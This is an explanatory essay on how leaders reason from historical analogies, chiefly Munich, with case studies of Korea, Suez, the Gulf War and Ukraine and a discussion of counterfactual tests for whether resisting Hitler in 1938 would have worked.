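# Historical analogies in foreign policy, from Munich to the AI race

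## What a historical analogy is and why leaders rely on them

A historical analogy is an inference from a past event to a present one. The person drawing it reasons that because the two situations are alike in some ways, they will be alike in others. The past event is the source case and the present situation is the target case. The most famous source case in foreign policy is the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Adolf Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war. They were at war with Germany within a year. Politicians have compared many later disputes with Munich, usually to argue against a concession.

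The lesson people draw from a source case is a general rule, such as "concessions invite further aggression". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) describes two steps in this reasoning, first inferring a general truth from the evidence of the past and then applying it to the case at hand. Either step can go wrong. Since the 1960s, historians and political scientists have studied how leaders take these steps, mostly in decisions about war and peace. The same kind of reasoning is now common in the debate about artificial intelligence, where people compare the present with the Manhattan Project, Sputnik, nuclear arms control and the Cold War.

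### The form of the inference

Written out, the inference is short. Source case A had features X and Y. Target case B has X. So B will have Y.

The conclusion does not necessarily follow, because A had thousands of features and B is bound to share many of them by chance. The inference holds only if X helped cause Y.

Suppose a government doubles the price of bread, and within a week rioters burn down the finance ministry. The president is an elderly general, the month is April, and a typical family spends half its income on bread. Some years later, a neighbouring government, also led by an elderly general, plans to double its own bread price in April, and an adviser warns of riots. Whether the warning is sound depends on how much families there spend on bread. If they spend a twentieth of their income on it, the general and the month are no reason to expect trouble. Now suppose a distant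 republic with a young civilian president plans to double the price of heating fuel in November, and families there spend half their income on fuel. That government should worry about riots, though hardly anyone would think to compare it with the first.

The general and the month are surface similarities, which are shared names, places, actors or images that need not affect the outcome. A causal similarity is a likeness in the conditions that produced the source case's outcome, such as the share of income that families spend on a necessity.

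A single case can't show what caused its outcome. The general, the month and the expensive bread were all present when the ministry burned. To say that expensive bread caused the riot is to make a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if some past condition had been different. In this case, the claim is that there would have been no riot if bread had been cheaper. Evidence for this has to come from outside the case, for instance from other price rises that did or didn't end in riots.

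Disputes over analogies often come down to this point. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, reviews the long argument over whether the Iraq war that began in 2003 was another Vietnam. In both wars, American troops fought insurgents in a distant country on behalf of a weak local government, and Washington tried much the same remedies: political reform, economic reconstruction and better security. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle objected in 2006 that the violence had different causes. Vietnam was a Maoist "people's war", in which insurgents and government competed for the loyalty of one population, whereas Iraq looked like a civil war between communities. Handing the fighting to a national army may help a government competing for a whole population's loyalty. In a war between sects, Biddle argued, it is likely to make things worse, because one side will see that army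 as the other side's militia.

Even a correct account of the source case may not be enough. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border between the world wars. French planners correctly understood that the defence had a decisive advantage on the Western Front in the First World War, where attackers suffered enormous losses for very little ground. But technology changed, and by 1940 tanks, infantry and aircraft working together could get past strongpoints and cut them off. For an analogy to hold, whatever allowed X to produce Y in the source case must also be present in the target case.

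### Why leaders reach for the past

According to History & Policy (2016), analogy is perhaps the most common way policymakers use history, but many historians are deeply suspicious of it because it seems to ignore context and complexity. Even a leader who accepts this criticism may have little else to go on in a crisis.

Leaders rely on analogies partly because they have little time and few relevant events to learn from. There have been too few confrontations between nuclear powers to work out reliable odds, and each had many interacting causes. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute points out, the past is the only data we have. Even deducing policy from theory, as the Bolsheviks tried to do in their first years in power, relies on history. As E-International Relations points out, Marxism is itself a distillation of history, and so is realism, which explains what states do by their pursuit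 of power and security.

Leaders also rely on analogies because their information is often ambiguous. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) compared this problem to one in vision. To someone looking with one eye, a nearby golf ball, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can all cast the same pattern on the retina, and the observer cannot tell which it is without another clue. Jervis thought that such cases are rare in vision but frequent in international politics. Troops moving up to a border may mean that a government plans to attack or that it fears an attack, and the government may also be trying to deceive observers.

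An analogy helps leaders interpret ambiguous evidence. Once a prime minister has decided that the ruler across the border is another Hitler, the troop movement no longer seems ambiguous. This makes analogies attractive but also dangerous, because the interpretation is based on Hitler's behavior in 1938 and not on any new information about the troops.

### What an analogy does in a decision

The political scientist Yaacov Vertzberger, in a 1986 article on policymakers as amateur historians, distinguished four functions that history serves in a decision. Policymakers use it to define the situation. They use it to settle roles, meaning who the parties are and what part their own state ought to play. They use it to choose a strategy, and finally to justify that strategy to other people. A president who thinks of Munich might define a border dispute as a dictator's first test of the West, take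 the role of Churchill over that of Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who signed the agreement, decide to refuse all concessions, and then go on television and talk about appeasement. (Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War*, later split the work that comes before the speech into six finer tasks.)

Defining the situation, settling roles and choosing a strategy are diagnostic uses of an analogy, because the policymaker is working out what is happening and what to do. The television speech may be a justifying use, in which someone defends a choice already made on other grounds. A better analogy might have led to a better policy if the original helped policymakers decide, but correcting one used only to persuade the audience would improve the speech without changing the policy.

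Policymakers use history both to make unfamiliar problems familiar and to market their policies (Brookings, 2016). E-International Relations describes people who "reason in reverse", starting from a policy they want and looking for a lesson to sell it. Its example is the claim that the United States could have won in Vietnam, which supporters of later interventions used against calls to bring troops home. Mumford argues that since the attacks of 11 September 2001, leaders have increasingly used analogies to justify policies rather than to diagnose problems. Mumford supports this with striking examples but no count of cases, and one of the examples, Britain's argument for attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, dates from 1956.

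The two uses are hard to tell apart. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Mumford cites, President George W. Bush met the National Security Council on 12 September 2001 and was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War of 1991. Bush wanted to prepare the public for a long war and had Vietnam in mind. Others in the administration were also thinking of Vietnam, but they drew different lessons from it. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, worried about fighting without a coherent plan. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wanted relentless bombing because pauses reminded him of Vietnam. In 2007 Bush returned to the Vietnam analogy, this time to argue against leaving Iraq.

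The early discussions took place in private, which suggests that people were using the analogy to diagnose the situation and not just for show. But Powell had been insisting on clear objectives for a decade and hardly needed the Vietnam analogy to reach that view in 2001, though he had served two tours in Vietnam and may well have formed it there. At the least, the episode shows that people can agree on a source case and still disagree on its lesson.

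### May's three theses

Much of the later research starts from *"Lessons" of the Past*, which the Harvard historian Ernest May published in 1973. May argued that foreign policy makers are often influenced by what they believe history teaches, that they ordinarily use history badly, and that they could use it more discerningly if they chose.

The quotation marks in May's title reflect his second thesis. RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) takes them as a sign of his belief that statesmen naturally look to the past for answers and more often than not do it poorly. On this reading, their main mistake is to fight the last war, reasoning directly from a recent event to the present one. In the passage Mumford quotes, May says that policymakers seize on the first analogy that comes to mind. They don't look for others, or stop to ask whether it fits or how it might mislead them.

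The word "ordinarily" is the weakest part of the second thesis. May worked from a handful of large American decisions, including the interventions in Korea and Vietnam. Such decisions attract historians partly because of what went wrong, and a minister who drew a sensible parallel and avoided a crisis leaves them much less to write about. Success is also hard to judge. E-International Relations cites the invasion of Iraq, which Bush proclaimed a success soon after Saddam Hussein fell and which most observers now regard as a disaster. Even so, in one poll about 48 percent of Americans called the decision to use force wrong and 43 percent called it right. These doubts would weaken a claim about outcomes more than they weaken the complaint about procedure, because failing to look for a second comparison is a fault even when the first one works out.

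### Which events people learn from

If policymakers take the first analogy that comes to mind, their choice depends on which events they learned most from. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people learn most from events they experienced first-hand, events from early in their adult lives, when they are forming their political views, and events that had great consequences for their nation, above all its last war. Mumford adds events so notorious that every generation knows them, which is why people born long after 1938 still think of Munich.

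All of this concerns the person who remembers the event, not whether the event resembles the current problem. Officials of about the same age will therefore tend to share a source case, as Americans who became politically aware during the Vietnam War did, so the people best placed to object to a comparison are likely to have the same one in mind. They also remember mostly the outcome. "People pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened", Jervis wrote. In the terms used above, they remember Y and lose track of X.

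Psychologists have described three tendencies that help explain the pattern. The first is availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A leader who does this will pick a vivid or recent source case over a dull one that fits better, and will overestimate the chance of a repeat.

Representativeness is the habit of judging whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member, while neglecting how common the category is. A uniformed dictator with a territorial claim looks like Hitler, and a leader who relies on that resemblance overlooks how few dictators with such claims have gone on to try to conquer a continent. Leaders who judge this way therefore tend to choose analogies for their surface similarity.

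When uprisings began in Arab countries in 2011, commentators immediately compared them with the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, an example of what Vertzberger had called an instant analogy. Mumford quotes Michael Zantovsky, a former press secretary to the Czech dissident and president Václav Havel, who found the similarities "too obvious and too numerous to ignore". Zantovsky pointed to the spontaneous crowds, the lack of organised leaders and the general loathing of the old regime. These similarities were real, but the governments that fell in 1989 had depended on the Soviet army, and Moscow had made it clear that the army would not intervene. Most Arab rulers did not depend on a foreign patron in this way. The 2011 uprisings brought limited democratic results.

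The last of the three is the persistence of beliefs. Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, and that they err more often by clinging to an established view than by giving one up too easily. Part of the evidence came from an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. The subjects took longer to recognise these cards than ordinary ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Once a subject had partly confirmed a wrong guess, nothing seemed able to change the answer. Similarly, a leader who has settled on a source case for an analogy interprets later evidence in light of it, including evidence that might have shown the choice to be a mistake.

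Jervis did not think this was simply irrational. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. But an astronomer who threw out the accepted theory at every odd reading would get nowhere, and neither would a foreign minister, who has to allow for deception as well as error. Being right doesn't show that someone reasoned more openly, either. Jervis observed that Churchill, like Chamberlain, fitted ambiguous news into what he already believed about Hitler, rather than asking whether the appeasers could better explain each Nazi move.

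## Munich: how one event became a rule against concessions

Chamberlain, Hitler, the French premier Édouard Daladier and the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini signed the Munich agreement in the early hours of 30 September 1938. Between 1 and 10 October, Czechoslovakia had to hand Germany the Sudetenland, a border region where about three million German speakers lived. The Czechoslovak government had no seat at the conference. The country lost its frontier fortifications along with the land, and in return Britain and France offered to guarantee the rest of it against unprovoked attack. In a speech that week, Hitler had called the Sudetenland his last territorial claim in Europe.

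German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939. At the end of that month Britain promised to defend Poland. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and two days later Britain and France declared war.

The usual lesson of Munich is that Hitler treated each concession as a reason to ask for more, and that an early firm stand would have stopped him with little bloodshed. Churchill went further on the second claim in 1946, saying that no war had ever been easier to prevent and that nobody need have fired a shot. The first claim fits what Hitler did between September 1938 and March 1939. The second is a counterfactual, and historians still argue over whether fighting in 1938 would have gone better than fighting in 1939.

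Politicians quickly turned the lesson into a general rule. The National Interest's *Not Everything Is Munich and Hitler* gives an example from 1945, soon after Hiroshima, when the US navy secretary, James Forrestal, argued against sharing nuclear secrets with Stalin. "We tried that once with Hitler", Forrestal said. "There are no returns on appeasement." He was applying the rule to a wartime ally only months after Germany's surrender.

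### Korea: a weak comparison and a defensible decision

North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel into South Korea on 25 June 1950. President Harry Truman later wrote that he spent the flight from Missouri back to Washington thinking about Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which Japan, Italy and Germany had seized in the 1930s while other powers stood by. Jeffrey Record (2008), in *Retiring Hitler and “Appeasement” from the National Security Debate*, quotes Truman's conclusion in his memoirs that "Communism was acting in Korea just as Hitler and the Japanese had acted". Within a week of the invasion, Truman had committed American ground troops.

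Memoirs are weak evidence of what someone thought years earlier. Truman also drew another comparison at the time, calling Korea the Greece of the Far East, according to an aide's notes from 26 June. American aid had helped the Greek government against communist insurgents from 1947, and Truman reasoned that the Soviet Union would take no further steps if the United States was as tough now. Greece was the more encouraging precedent because the policy had worked there without American troops in combat.

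The argument relied on one similarity between the cases, which was that each involved open conquest across a border in defiance of an international body set up to prevent it. That similarity was arguably causally relevant, because if governments learn from one unpunished invasion that the next will also go unpunished, it matters little whether the invader is fascist or communist.

Truman overlooked who wanted the war. Hitler set his own timetable, whereas the pressure for war in Korea came from the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, who repeatedly asked Stalin for permission to attack. Soviet documents that became available in the 1990s show that Stalin agreed only in early 1950, when American intervention seemed unlikely, and insisted that Kim get Mao Zedong's consent too. The United States had given Stalin some grounds for that view by withdrawing its combat troops from South Korea in 1949,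 after its military planners judged the country to be of little strategic value. May's account of the decision centers on how officials who had calculated that Korea was not worth a war changed their minds in days, without redoing the calculation.

The decision to resist is still easy to defend. South Korea survived, and Stalin, who had approved the attack because he expected no American response, might well have been encouraged to support others if there had been none. By October the invasion had failed, but Truman let his forces continue into the north to unify the country. China then entered the war, which ended in July 1953 near the original line, after more than 36,000 Americans and far more Koreans and Chinese had died. A president thinking about the 1930s had a reason to resist the invasion but no guidance on where to stop, because the war against Hitler had continued until the Allies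 took Berlin.

### Suez: reading a leader's character

On 26 July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the mostly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. He promised the shareholders compensation and said the canal's revenue would help pay for a dam at Aswan, for which the United States had just withdrawn its funding. Britain's prime minister was Anthony Eden, who had resigned as Chamberlain's foreign secretary in February 1938 over talks with Mussolini. If, as Jervis argued, people learn most from what they lived through themselves, Eden was especially likely to compare a new dictator with those of the 1930s.

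Eden first compared Nasser to Mussolini. "I have never thought Nasser a Hitler", he wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower on 5 August, in a letter that Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis* reprints, because Nasser had "no warlike people behind him", but he thought the parallel with Mussolini was close. By early September he was using Hitler as the comparison. In a passage that Mumford quotes, Eden described how Hitler had built up his position by a series of planned movements and called the seizure of the canal the opening move in a similar campaign. He warned that the case for waiting was the one that had prevailed in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. A few weeks later, in *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower*, he wrote that Nasser was in Russian hands "just as Mussolini was in Hitler's". Eden had changed his analogy twice in about two months without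 changing his recommendation.

In public Eden was vaguer. The Spectator (1956) pointed out that the *Manchester Guardian* had written as though his August broadcast drew a parallel with Munich, when he had spoken only of the consequences of "giving in to Fascism". But he did not need to name Munich to evoke it. When he told the Commons on 12 September that the government would not follow a policy of "abject appeasement", The Illustrated London News' *The Government are not prepared to embark on a policy of abject* (1956) said he was recalling the dark days of 1938.

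This argument depended almost entirely on Nasser's character. In the broadcast, carried in British Movietone News' *The Prime Minister on Suez* (1956), Eden said that the quarrel was with Nasser personally, and that nobody could trust him to keep an agreement. Once a government believes that, the details of the dispute stop mattering. It will think his offer of compensation is worthless and that a deal on the canal would only give him time to prepare the next seizure. The only remedy it can see is to remove him, and in the letter of 5 August Eden listed Nasser's removal among Britain's aims.

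Eden passed over large differences, including the biggest, which he had named himself. Nasser had no army that could threaten Europe, and he had not invaded anyone. The canal lay in Egypt, and the company's concession had only twelve years left. According to Cabinet minutes that Spartacus Educational reprints, ministers conceded in private on 27 July that, in narrow legal terms, Nasser had only bought out the shareholders. They therefore agreed to argue on wider grounds, including Egypt's supposed inability to run the canal. When most of the foreign pilots walked out in September, Egypt kept the ships moving with its own pilots and new recruits.

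At the same meeting, nine days before Eden's letter about Mussolini, the Cabinet accepted force as a last resort. The timing suggests that the comparison with the 1930s helped to justify a decision that oil and prestige had already produced. But the comparison wasn't only a justification. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, called Nasser "an Asiatic Mussolini" in his diary on the day of the meeting, as History News Network's *Sixty Years After the Suez Crisis, It’s Time to Correct Misconceptions* points out in Eden's defence. Eisenhower wrote of Eden's "apparent fixation" that delay might mean catastrophe in a private note to his own secretary of state, where he had no reason to flatter or insult Eden. The note is in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Involvement in the Suez Committee; the Anderson Mission to Saudi Arabia*. Edward Heath, then the government's chief whip, remembered Eden reading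 into intelligence reports the signs he wanted of Nasser's weakness at home.

The best evidence against Eden's reasoning comes from people who shared his opinion of Nasser. On 2 August Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, told the Commons that Nasser's methods were "exactly the same that we encountered from Mussolini and Hitler". In the same speech, he said it would be difficult to find a legal justification for force in anything Nasser had done, apart from stopping Israeli ships (Hansard, 1956). By September he was asking what would happen after a quick victory. He predicted that the Arab states would rally to Egypt and oil supplies would get worse, and asked whether Britain meant to garrison a country its troops had only just left (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1956).

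Eisenhower made a similar objection on 2 September in *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*. He wrote that keeping the canal open and stopping Nasser from becoming a menace were separate problems, and that the same methods might not solve both. He warned that force would unite the peoples of the region against the West, perhaps for a generation. Six days later, in a letter quoted by the History Learning Site, he told Eden that they agreed about Nasser's intentions but differed over how Arabs would react. Knowledge about Hitler could not have settled that question, because Britain did not have to worry about turning a continent of former colonies against itself when it considered fighting Germany.

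Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October by secret arrangement with Britain and France, which then bombed Egyptian airfields and landed troops at the canal, claiming to separate the two sides. American opposition and a run on the pound forced Eden to stop within days. Egypt blocked the canal, several European countries had to ration petrol, and Eden resigned in January. Margaret Thatcher later blamed Nasser's victory for much that followed, including the overthrow of the pro-Western monarchy in Iraq in 1958. Even if Thatcher was right, these events followed a failed invasion, so they are weak evidence of what a negotiated settlement would have led to.

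Gilmour (1960) wrote in *Half Circle* that Chamberlain had treated Hitler and Mussolini like gentlemen from before 1914, and that Eden then treated Nasser like Hitler or Mussolini during the Suez crisis. On this account, both prime ministers made the mistake of treating their opponents like those of an earlier period.

### Kuwait: Munich against Vietnam

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon annexed it. On 8 August, President George H. W. Bush announced that he was sending American troops to Saudi Arabia. "Appeasement does not work", Bush said, and added that Saddam Hussein, like the aggressors of the 1930s, was a dictator threatening his neighbours.

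Iraq's invasion of Kuwait resembled Hitler's aggression more closely than Suez had. Saddam had seized a whole state, his army stood on the Saudi border, and with Kuwait's oil he controlled about a fifth of the world's known reserves. But Germany in 1939 could reasonably hope to defeat its neighbours one after another, while Iraq had about 18 million people and had just fought Iran for eight years without winning. Record notes that Saddam could never have overcome American military dominance in the Gulf. Saddam was also much more careful than Hitler about his own survival. He had used chemical weapons freely on Kurdish villagers and Iranian infantry, who could not retaliate in kind, but Record notes that he held them back from Israel and American troops in the war that followed.

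Bush also had to deal with Americans who were thinking of Vietnam. In November he promised that a war with Iraq would not be "another Vietnam", and in January, as the bombing began, he promised that the troops would not have to fight with one hand tied behind their back. The Senate had authorised the war four days earlier by only 52 votes to 47.

People used Munich to decide whether to resist, and Vietnam to show what happens to a country that fights without a clear aim or enough force, so the two analogies did not directly contradict each other. George H. W. Bush's policy in the Gulf War drew on both. He refused to trade territory for an Iraqi withdrawal, sent more than half a million troops, and kept to the limited aim of freeing Kuwait. He stopped after a hundred hours of ground fighting, leaving Saddam in power.

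That ending is hard to reconcile with the speech of 8 August. The Allies would not have stopped at the German border in 1945 and left Hitler in Berlin. Either Bush had never quite believed the comparison, or the fear of another Vietnam was stronger once the troops had reached their objective. Saddam spent the next twelve years under sanctions and air patrols and did not invade another country. Record's *Appeasement Reconsidered* describes how the same two comparisons returned in 2003, when supporters of invading Iraq cited Munich and opponents warned of Vietnam.

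### The case for retiring Hitler

Record, who taught strategy at the US Air War College, counted Jimmy Carter as the only president between 1945 and 2008 who did not routinely invoke Munich. He wanted the comparison dropped altogether. His main argument is that Hitler was unusual in being both unappeasable and undeterrable. No concession the democracies could offer would have satisfied him, and he wanted a war and thought he could win it. He also had the most powerful army in Europe.

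Record then considers the leaders whom politicians have compared with Hitler. Stalin had the power but was cautious, and stayed close to the lines his armies had reached in 1945. Mao was less cautious, but China was weak. Ho Chi Minh could not be deterred, but his aims were confined to his own region. Record finds only one adversary that matched Hitler on both traits, the terrorist network al-Qaeda, but it lacked the power.

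Record also counts as appeasement some successful concessions that the word now excludes. Between 1896 and 1903 Britain gave way to the United States on the Venezuelan border, the Alaskan border and the right to build a canal across Central America. These concessions touched no vital British interest, and they turned a possible enemy into an eventual ally. Record's other examples are weaker. He includes Ronald Reagan's 1987 missile treaty with Moscow, though the Soviet Union gave up more missiles under it than the United States did. But he needs only a few successes to show that conceding to a rival does not always end as it did in 1938. Churchill said in 1950 that appeasement might be good or bad according to the circumstances, and that from a position of strength it could be "magnanimous and noble".

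E-International Relations adds that people who cite Munich present appeasement and resistance as the only choices, although governments have combined the two. Kennedy did both over Cuba in 1962, even though he invoked the 1930s in public during the crisis.

If Record is right that nothing could have deterred Hitler, then Hitler's case is not evidence that early firmness deters aggressors, and that half of the Munich lesson has to rest on other cases. Stalin is a better case because he was cautious, and a show of resolve may change what a cautious man does. Truman's stand in Korea is therefore easier to defend if Stalin was not another Hitler.

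### Munich as a warning

Record's argument also depends on hindsight, as he partly admits when he remarks that Munich would probably be a footnote if Hitler had died the day after the conference. Chamberlain could not know what kind of dictator he was facing, and neither can a leader today. Knowing that dictators like Hitler are rare doesn't help a leader much in judging whether a particular one is like him.

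Suppose that one in twenty rulers who demand a neighbour's territory will never be satisfied. (The figure is invented, and nobody has a good one.) A government that fights all twenty will fight nineteen wars it could have avoided, while one that concedes to all twenty will eventually strengthen the ruler who can't be satisfied. Given how destructive the Second World War was, conceding to all twenty could still be the worse mistake. Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison, because a war started as a precaution might now be as bad as the war the government fears.

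Munich is still useful as a reason to check whether a concession would leave a country unable to resist the next demand, but not as a prediction. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, it lost the fortifications it needed to resist further demands, and that would have been true whatever Hitler's character. Concessions of this sort are dangerous even when the other side seems reasonable, because its aims may grow as the obstacles disappear.

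The three decisions look different under this test. Letting Iraq keep Kuwait would have given Saddam money for weapons and a longer border with Saudi Arabia. American planners estimated that losing South Korea would do little military harm to the United States, so the case for fighting rested on what Stalin would infer from the loss. Suez is the least like Munich. Eden could point out that half of Western Europe's oil came through the canal, but Nasser could cut it off only by giving up the revenue he had seized the canal to get. Egypt closed the canal only after Britain and France attacked.

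### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought the Munich analogy back into daily use, partly because European and American leaders meet in that city every February for a security conference. After the 2024 meeting, Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council think tank, wrote that "the stench of appeasement" had hung over it. The Daily Economy's *It Is Not 1938* quotes him as an example of a lazy shortcut. The Quincy Institute's *Appeasement Is Underrated* objects to the analogy's assumption that dictators are unalterably aggressive.

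The comparison became more pointed in 2025, when the United States began pressing for a settlement. In February, after Washington said Ukraine was unlikely to regain its old borders or join NATO, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called this appeasement, which she said had never worked. In December the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Vladimir Putin would not stop at Ukraine, just as the Sudetenland had not been enough for Hitler.

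One similarity is causal, because losing defensible territory would make Ukraine easier to attack again, as it did Czechoslovakia. During 2025 Russia demanded the part of the Donetsk region that its army had failed to capture, which contains some of Ukraine's strongest defensive positions. But Czechoslovakia gave way without fighting, whereas Ukraine had by then fought for more than three years and inflicted enormous losses, and Russia has nuclear weapons. Putin's own record is also better evidence of his intentions than Hitler's record is. He took Crimea in 2014, signed two ceasefire agreements over eastern Ukraine and invaded in 2022. Merz's supporters think concessions encouraged him, while their critics think he was reacting to Ukraine's growing ties with NATO. Knowing what happened in 1938 doesn't help determine which view is right.

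People who fear escalation more than appeasement prefer to compare the war in Ukraine with 1914. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, did so in December 2022, recalling leaders who had stumbled into a war none of them would have entered had they foreseen the Europe of 1918. Munich and 1914 lead to opposite advice because they assume different kinds of opponent, a contrast Jervis drew in 1976. Firmness may restrain a state that wants more, but a frightened one may take it as a threat and respond in kind. Between 2022 and 2025 Western governments sent Ukraine tanks, then longer-range missiles and fighter aircraft, and no direct war between Russia and NATO followed. This counts somewhat against the 1914 comparison, though those governments had moved slowly because they were worried about such a war.

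Others look to the Korean armistice of 1953. The historian Carter Malkasian argued in 2023 that it was the most realistic model for Ukraine, with a ceasefire along the front line, no peace treaty, and neither side giving up its claims. In Korea the two sides negotiated for two years while the fighting went on. The armistice has held for more than seventy years, at least partly because the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953 and kept troops there. Czechoslovakia had only an offer to guarantee its borders. When German troops entered Prague, Chamberlain told the Commons that Britain's offer no longer applied, because the state had ceased to exist when Slovakia declared independence the day before.

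## Would resisting Hitler in 1938 have worked? Counterfactuals as a test of lessons

Chamberlain's policy failed in the sense that war came anyway. That doesn't show it was a mistake, any more than a patient's death shows that the doctor chose the wrong treatment. It was a mistake only if some other policy open to Britain in 1938 would have ended better. Politicians who cite Munich rarely say what would have happened if Britain had refused Hitler's demands, and without that claim "appeasement failed" is no use as advice.

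Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who can't run an experiment have only two ways to support a causal claim about a single event. They can use a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened without the supposed cause, or they can bring in similar cases in which that cause was absent. A single case can't support a conclusion by itself because a study's degrees of freedom equal the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one. With one case and one cause, the result is minus one, so the researcher has to add cases, real or imagined.

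### Six criteria for an imagined case

Imagined cases cost nothing, and people tend to imagine the ones that suit them. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for telling better counterfactuals from worse ones:

1. Clarity: say exactly what would have been different (the antecedent) and exactly what would have followed from it (the consequent).
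2. Logical consistency: the assumptions that lead from one to the other must be compatible with each other and with the antecedent. Philosophers call this cotenability.
3. Historical consistency: change as few known facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: rely on principles that fit what is already well established about how states and people behave.
5. Statistical consistency: the same, for well-established statistical patterns.
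6. Projectability: the principles must have further implications that someone can check against real events.

Cotenability is the least familiar of these and the one people most often get wrong. Fearon illustrates it with the First World War. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had argued that a widespread belief in the advantages of attacking first helped cause the war. If leaders had understood the strength of the defence, he suggested, armies would have mobilised more slowly and statesmen would have had time to correct their mistakes. Scott Sagan objected that one cannot remove the belief and leave the rest of 1914 as it was. The powers had adopted offensive plans partly to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, they could not have made credible threats on an ally's behalf, and that might have led to war by another route.

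People sometimes take the criterion too far and reject a counterfactual because its antecedent could never have happened. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) responds with the example of a car that hits a wall at 100 kilometres an hour. We don't have to explain why the driver would have slowed down to say that nobody would have been hurt at 40. Fearon similarly holds that a critic has to show that the change would have brought about other changes that would have affected the outcome.

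Levy (2015) later revised the list in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. He treats the statistical criterion and projectability as parts of the fit with theory, and adds three rules. The chain of events should be short, because every extra link is another chance for something unforeseen to happen. The analyst should ask whether events might have returned to their original course, and should compare a counterfactual with its best rival rather than judge it alone.

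### Who would have had to resist, and how

Khong wrote a chapter on confronting Hitler for Tetlock and Belkin's volume. The 1938 case is a good one for trying out the criteria because so many people feel sure of the answer. The first difficulty is clarity, because "resisting Hitler" might mean warning him in the summer that Britain would fight, rejecting his terms in September, or going to war. People also disagree about what resistance would have achieved. Some think Hitler would have backed down, some that his generals would have overthrown him, and others only that a war in 1938 would have gone better than the one that began in 1939.

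Most people who imagine resistance imagine Churchill as prime minister, but putting him in office by 1938 means changing several years of British politics. He had been out of government since 1929 and had quarrelled with his party over India and the abdication of Edward VIII. Even as prime minister, he would probably have accepted the occupation of the Rhineland and the annexation of Austria much as Chamberlain did, and disagreed with him only over Czechoslovakia. Eden, who had resigned in February 1938, and Duff Cooper, the navy minister who resigned over Munich, are less far-fetched choices, but either would have had to lead a party that overwhelmingly supported Chamberlain.

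An earlier stand would have required even bigger changes. When Germany occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, appealed to Britain to mobilise. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin replied that he knew the British people and they wanted peace, and Flandin was convinced that France would not act alone.

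The smallest change that could have led Britain to fight in 1938 leaves Chamberlain as prime minister. On 24 September he came home from his second meeting with Hitler with much harsher terms than he had expected. The next day his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the Cabinet that he could not support them. The Foreign Office announced on the 26th that Britain would stand by France if France went to Czechoslovakia's aid, and the navy mobilised on the 28th. Hitler had told his army to be ready to attack by 1 October, but on the afternoon of the 28th he accepted Mussolini's suggestion of a conference. Had he refused, Britain would probably have been at war within days.

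This is an excellent antecedent by Levy's standard, since we have to rewrite less history when leaders came close to another choice. But it begins with Hitler choosing war, so it can't show that firmness would have kept the peace. It can only help us judge whether 1938 was a better year to fight.

### Was 1938 a better year to fight than 1939?

Defenders of Chamberlain say that Munich gave Britain a year to rearm. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, go further and argue that buying time to rearm was the main purpose of appeasement. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi menace and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. They believed that the military balance had shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade, so they tried to delay the confrontation until then.

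Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, disputed the view that Chamberlain was buying time, and his behaviour after Munich also counts against it. He told the Cabinet at the end of October that people had put a good deal of false emphasis on rearmament, as though the agreement made more of it necessary. If he had only been buying time, he would surely have wanted to use it. But his motives don't matter for the counterfactual, because a year's delay could have helped or hurt Britain whether he was playing for time or thought he had secured a lasting peace.

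The delay helped Britain in the air. In September 1938 the Royal Air Force had about five squadrons of modern fighters, and its radar stations covered little more than the approaches to the Thames. A year later it had more than twenty modern fighter squadrons and a chain of radar stations along most of the east and south coasts. British ministers in 1938 expected bombers to devastate London in the first weeks of a war. They were wrong, since Germany had no bases near enough for fighters to escort its bombers to Britain, and the German air force concluded in a study that September that it could do little more than disrupt the country. Britain needed its new fighters in 1940 because Germany had by then conquered France and the Low Countries.

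The delay helped Germany on land. In 1938 Czechoslovakia had mobilised more than a million men behind strong, though unfinished, fortifications, and Germany would have had to send most of its army against them. General Alfred Jodl testified at Nuremberg that this would have left five regular and seven reserve divisions to face about a hundred French ones, in western fortifications that were still being built. Jodl was on trial for planning aggressive war and had reason to make Germany look weak, but other German records also show how few troops were in the west. After March 1939 Germany controlled the Czech weapons and arms factories. Three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked in the west in May 1940 relied largely on Czech tanks.

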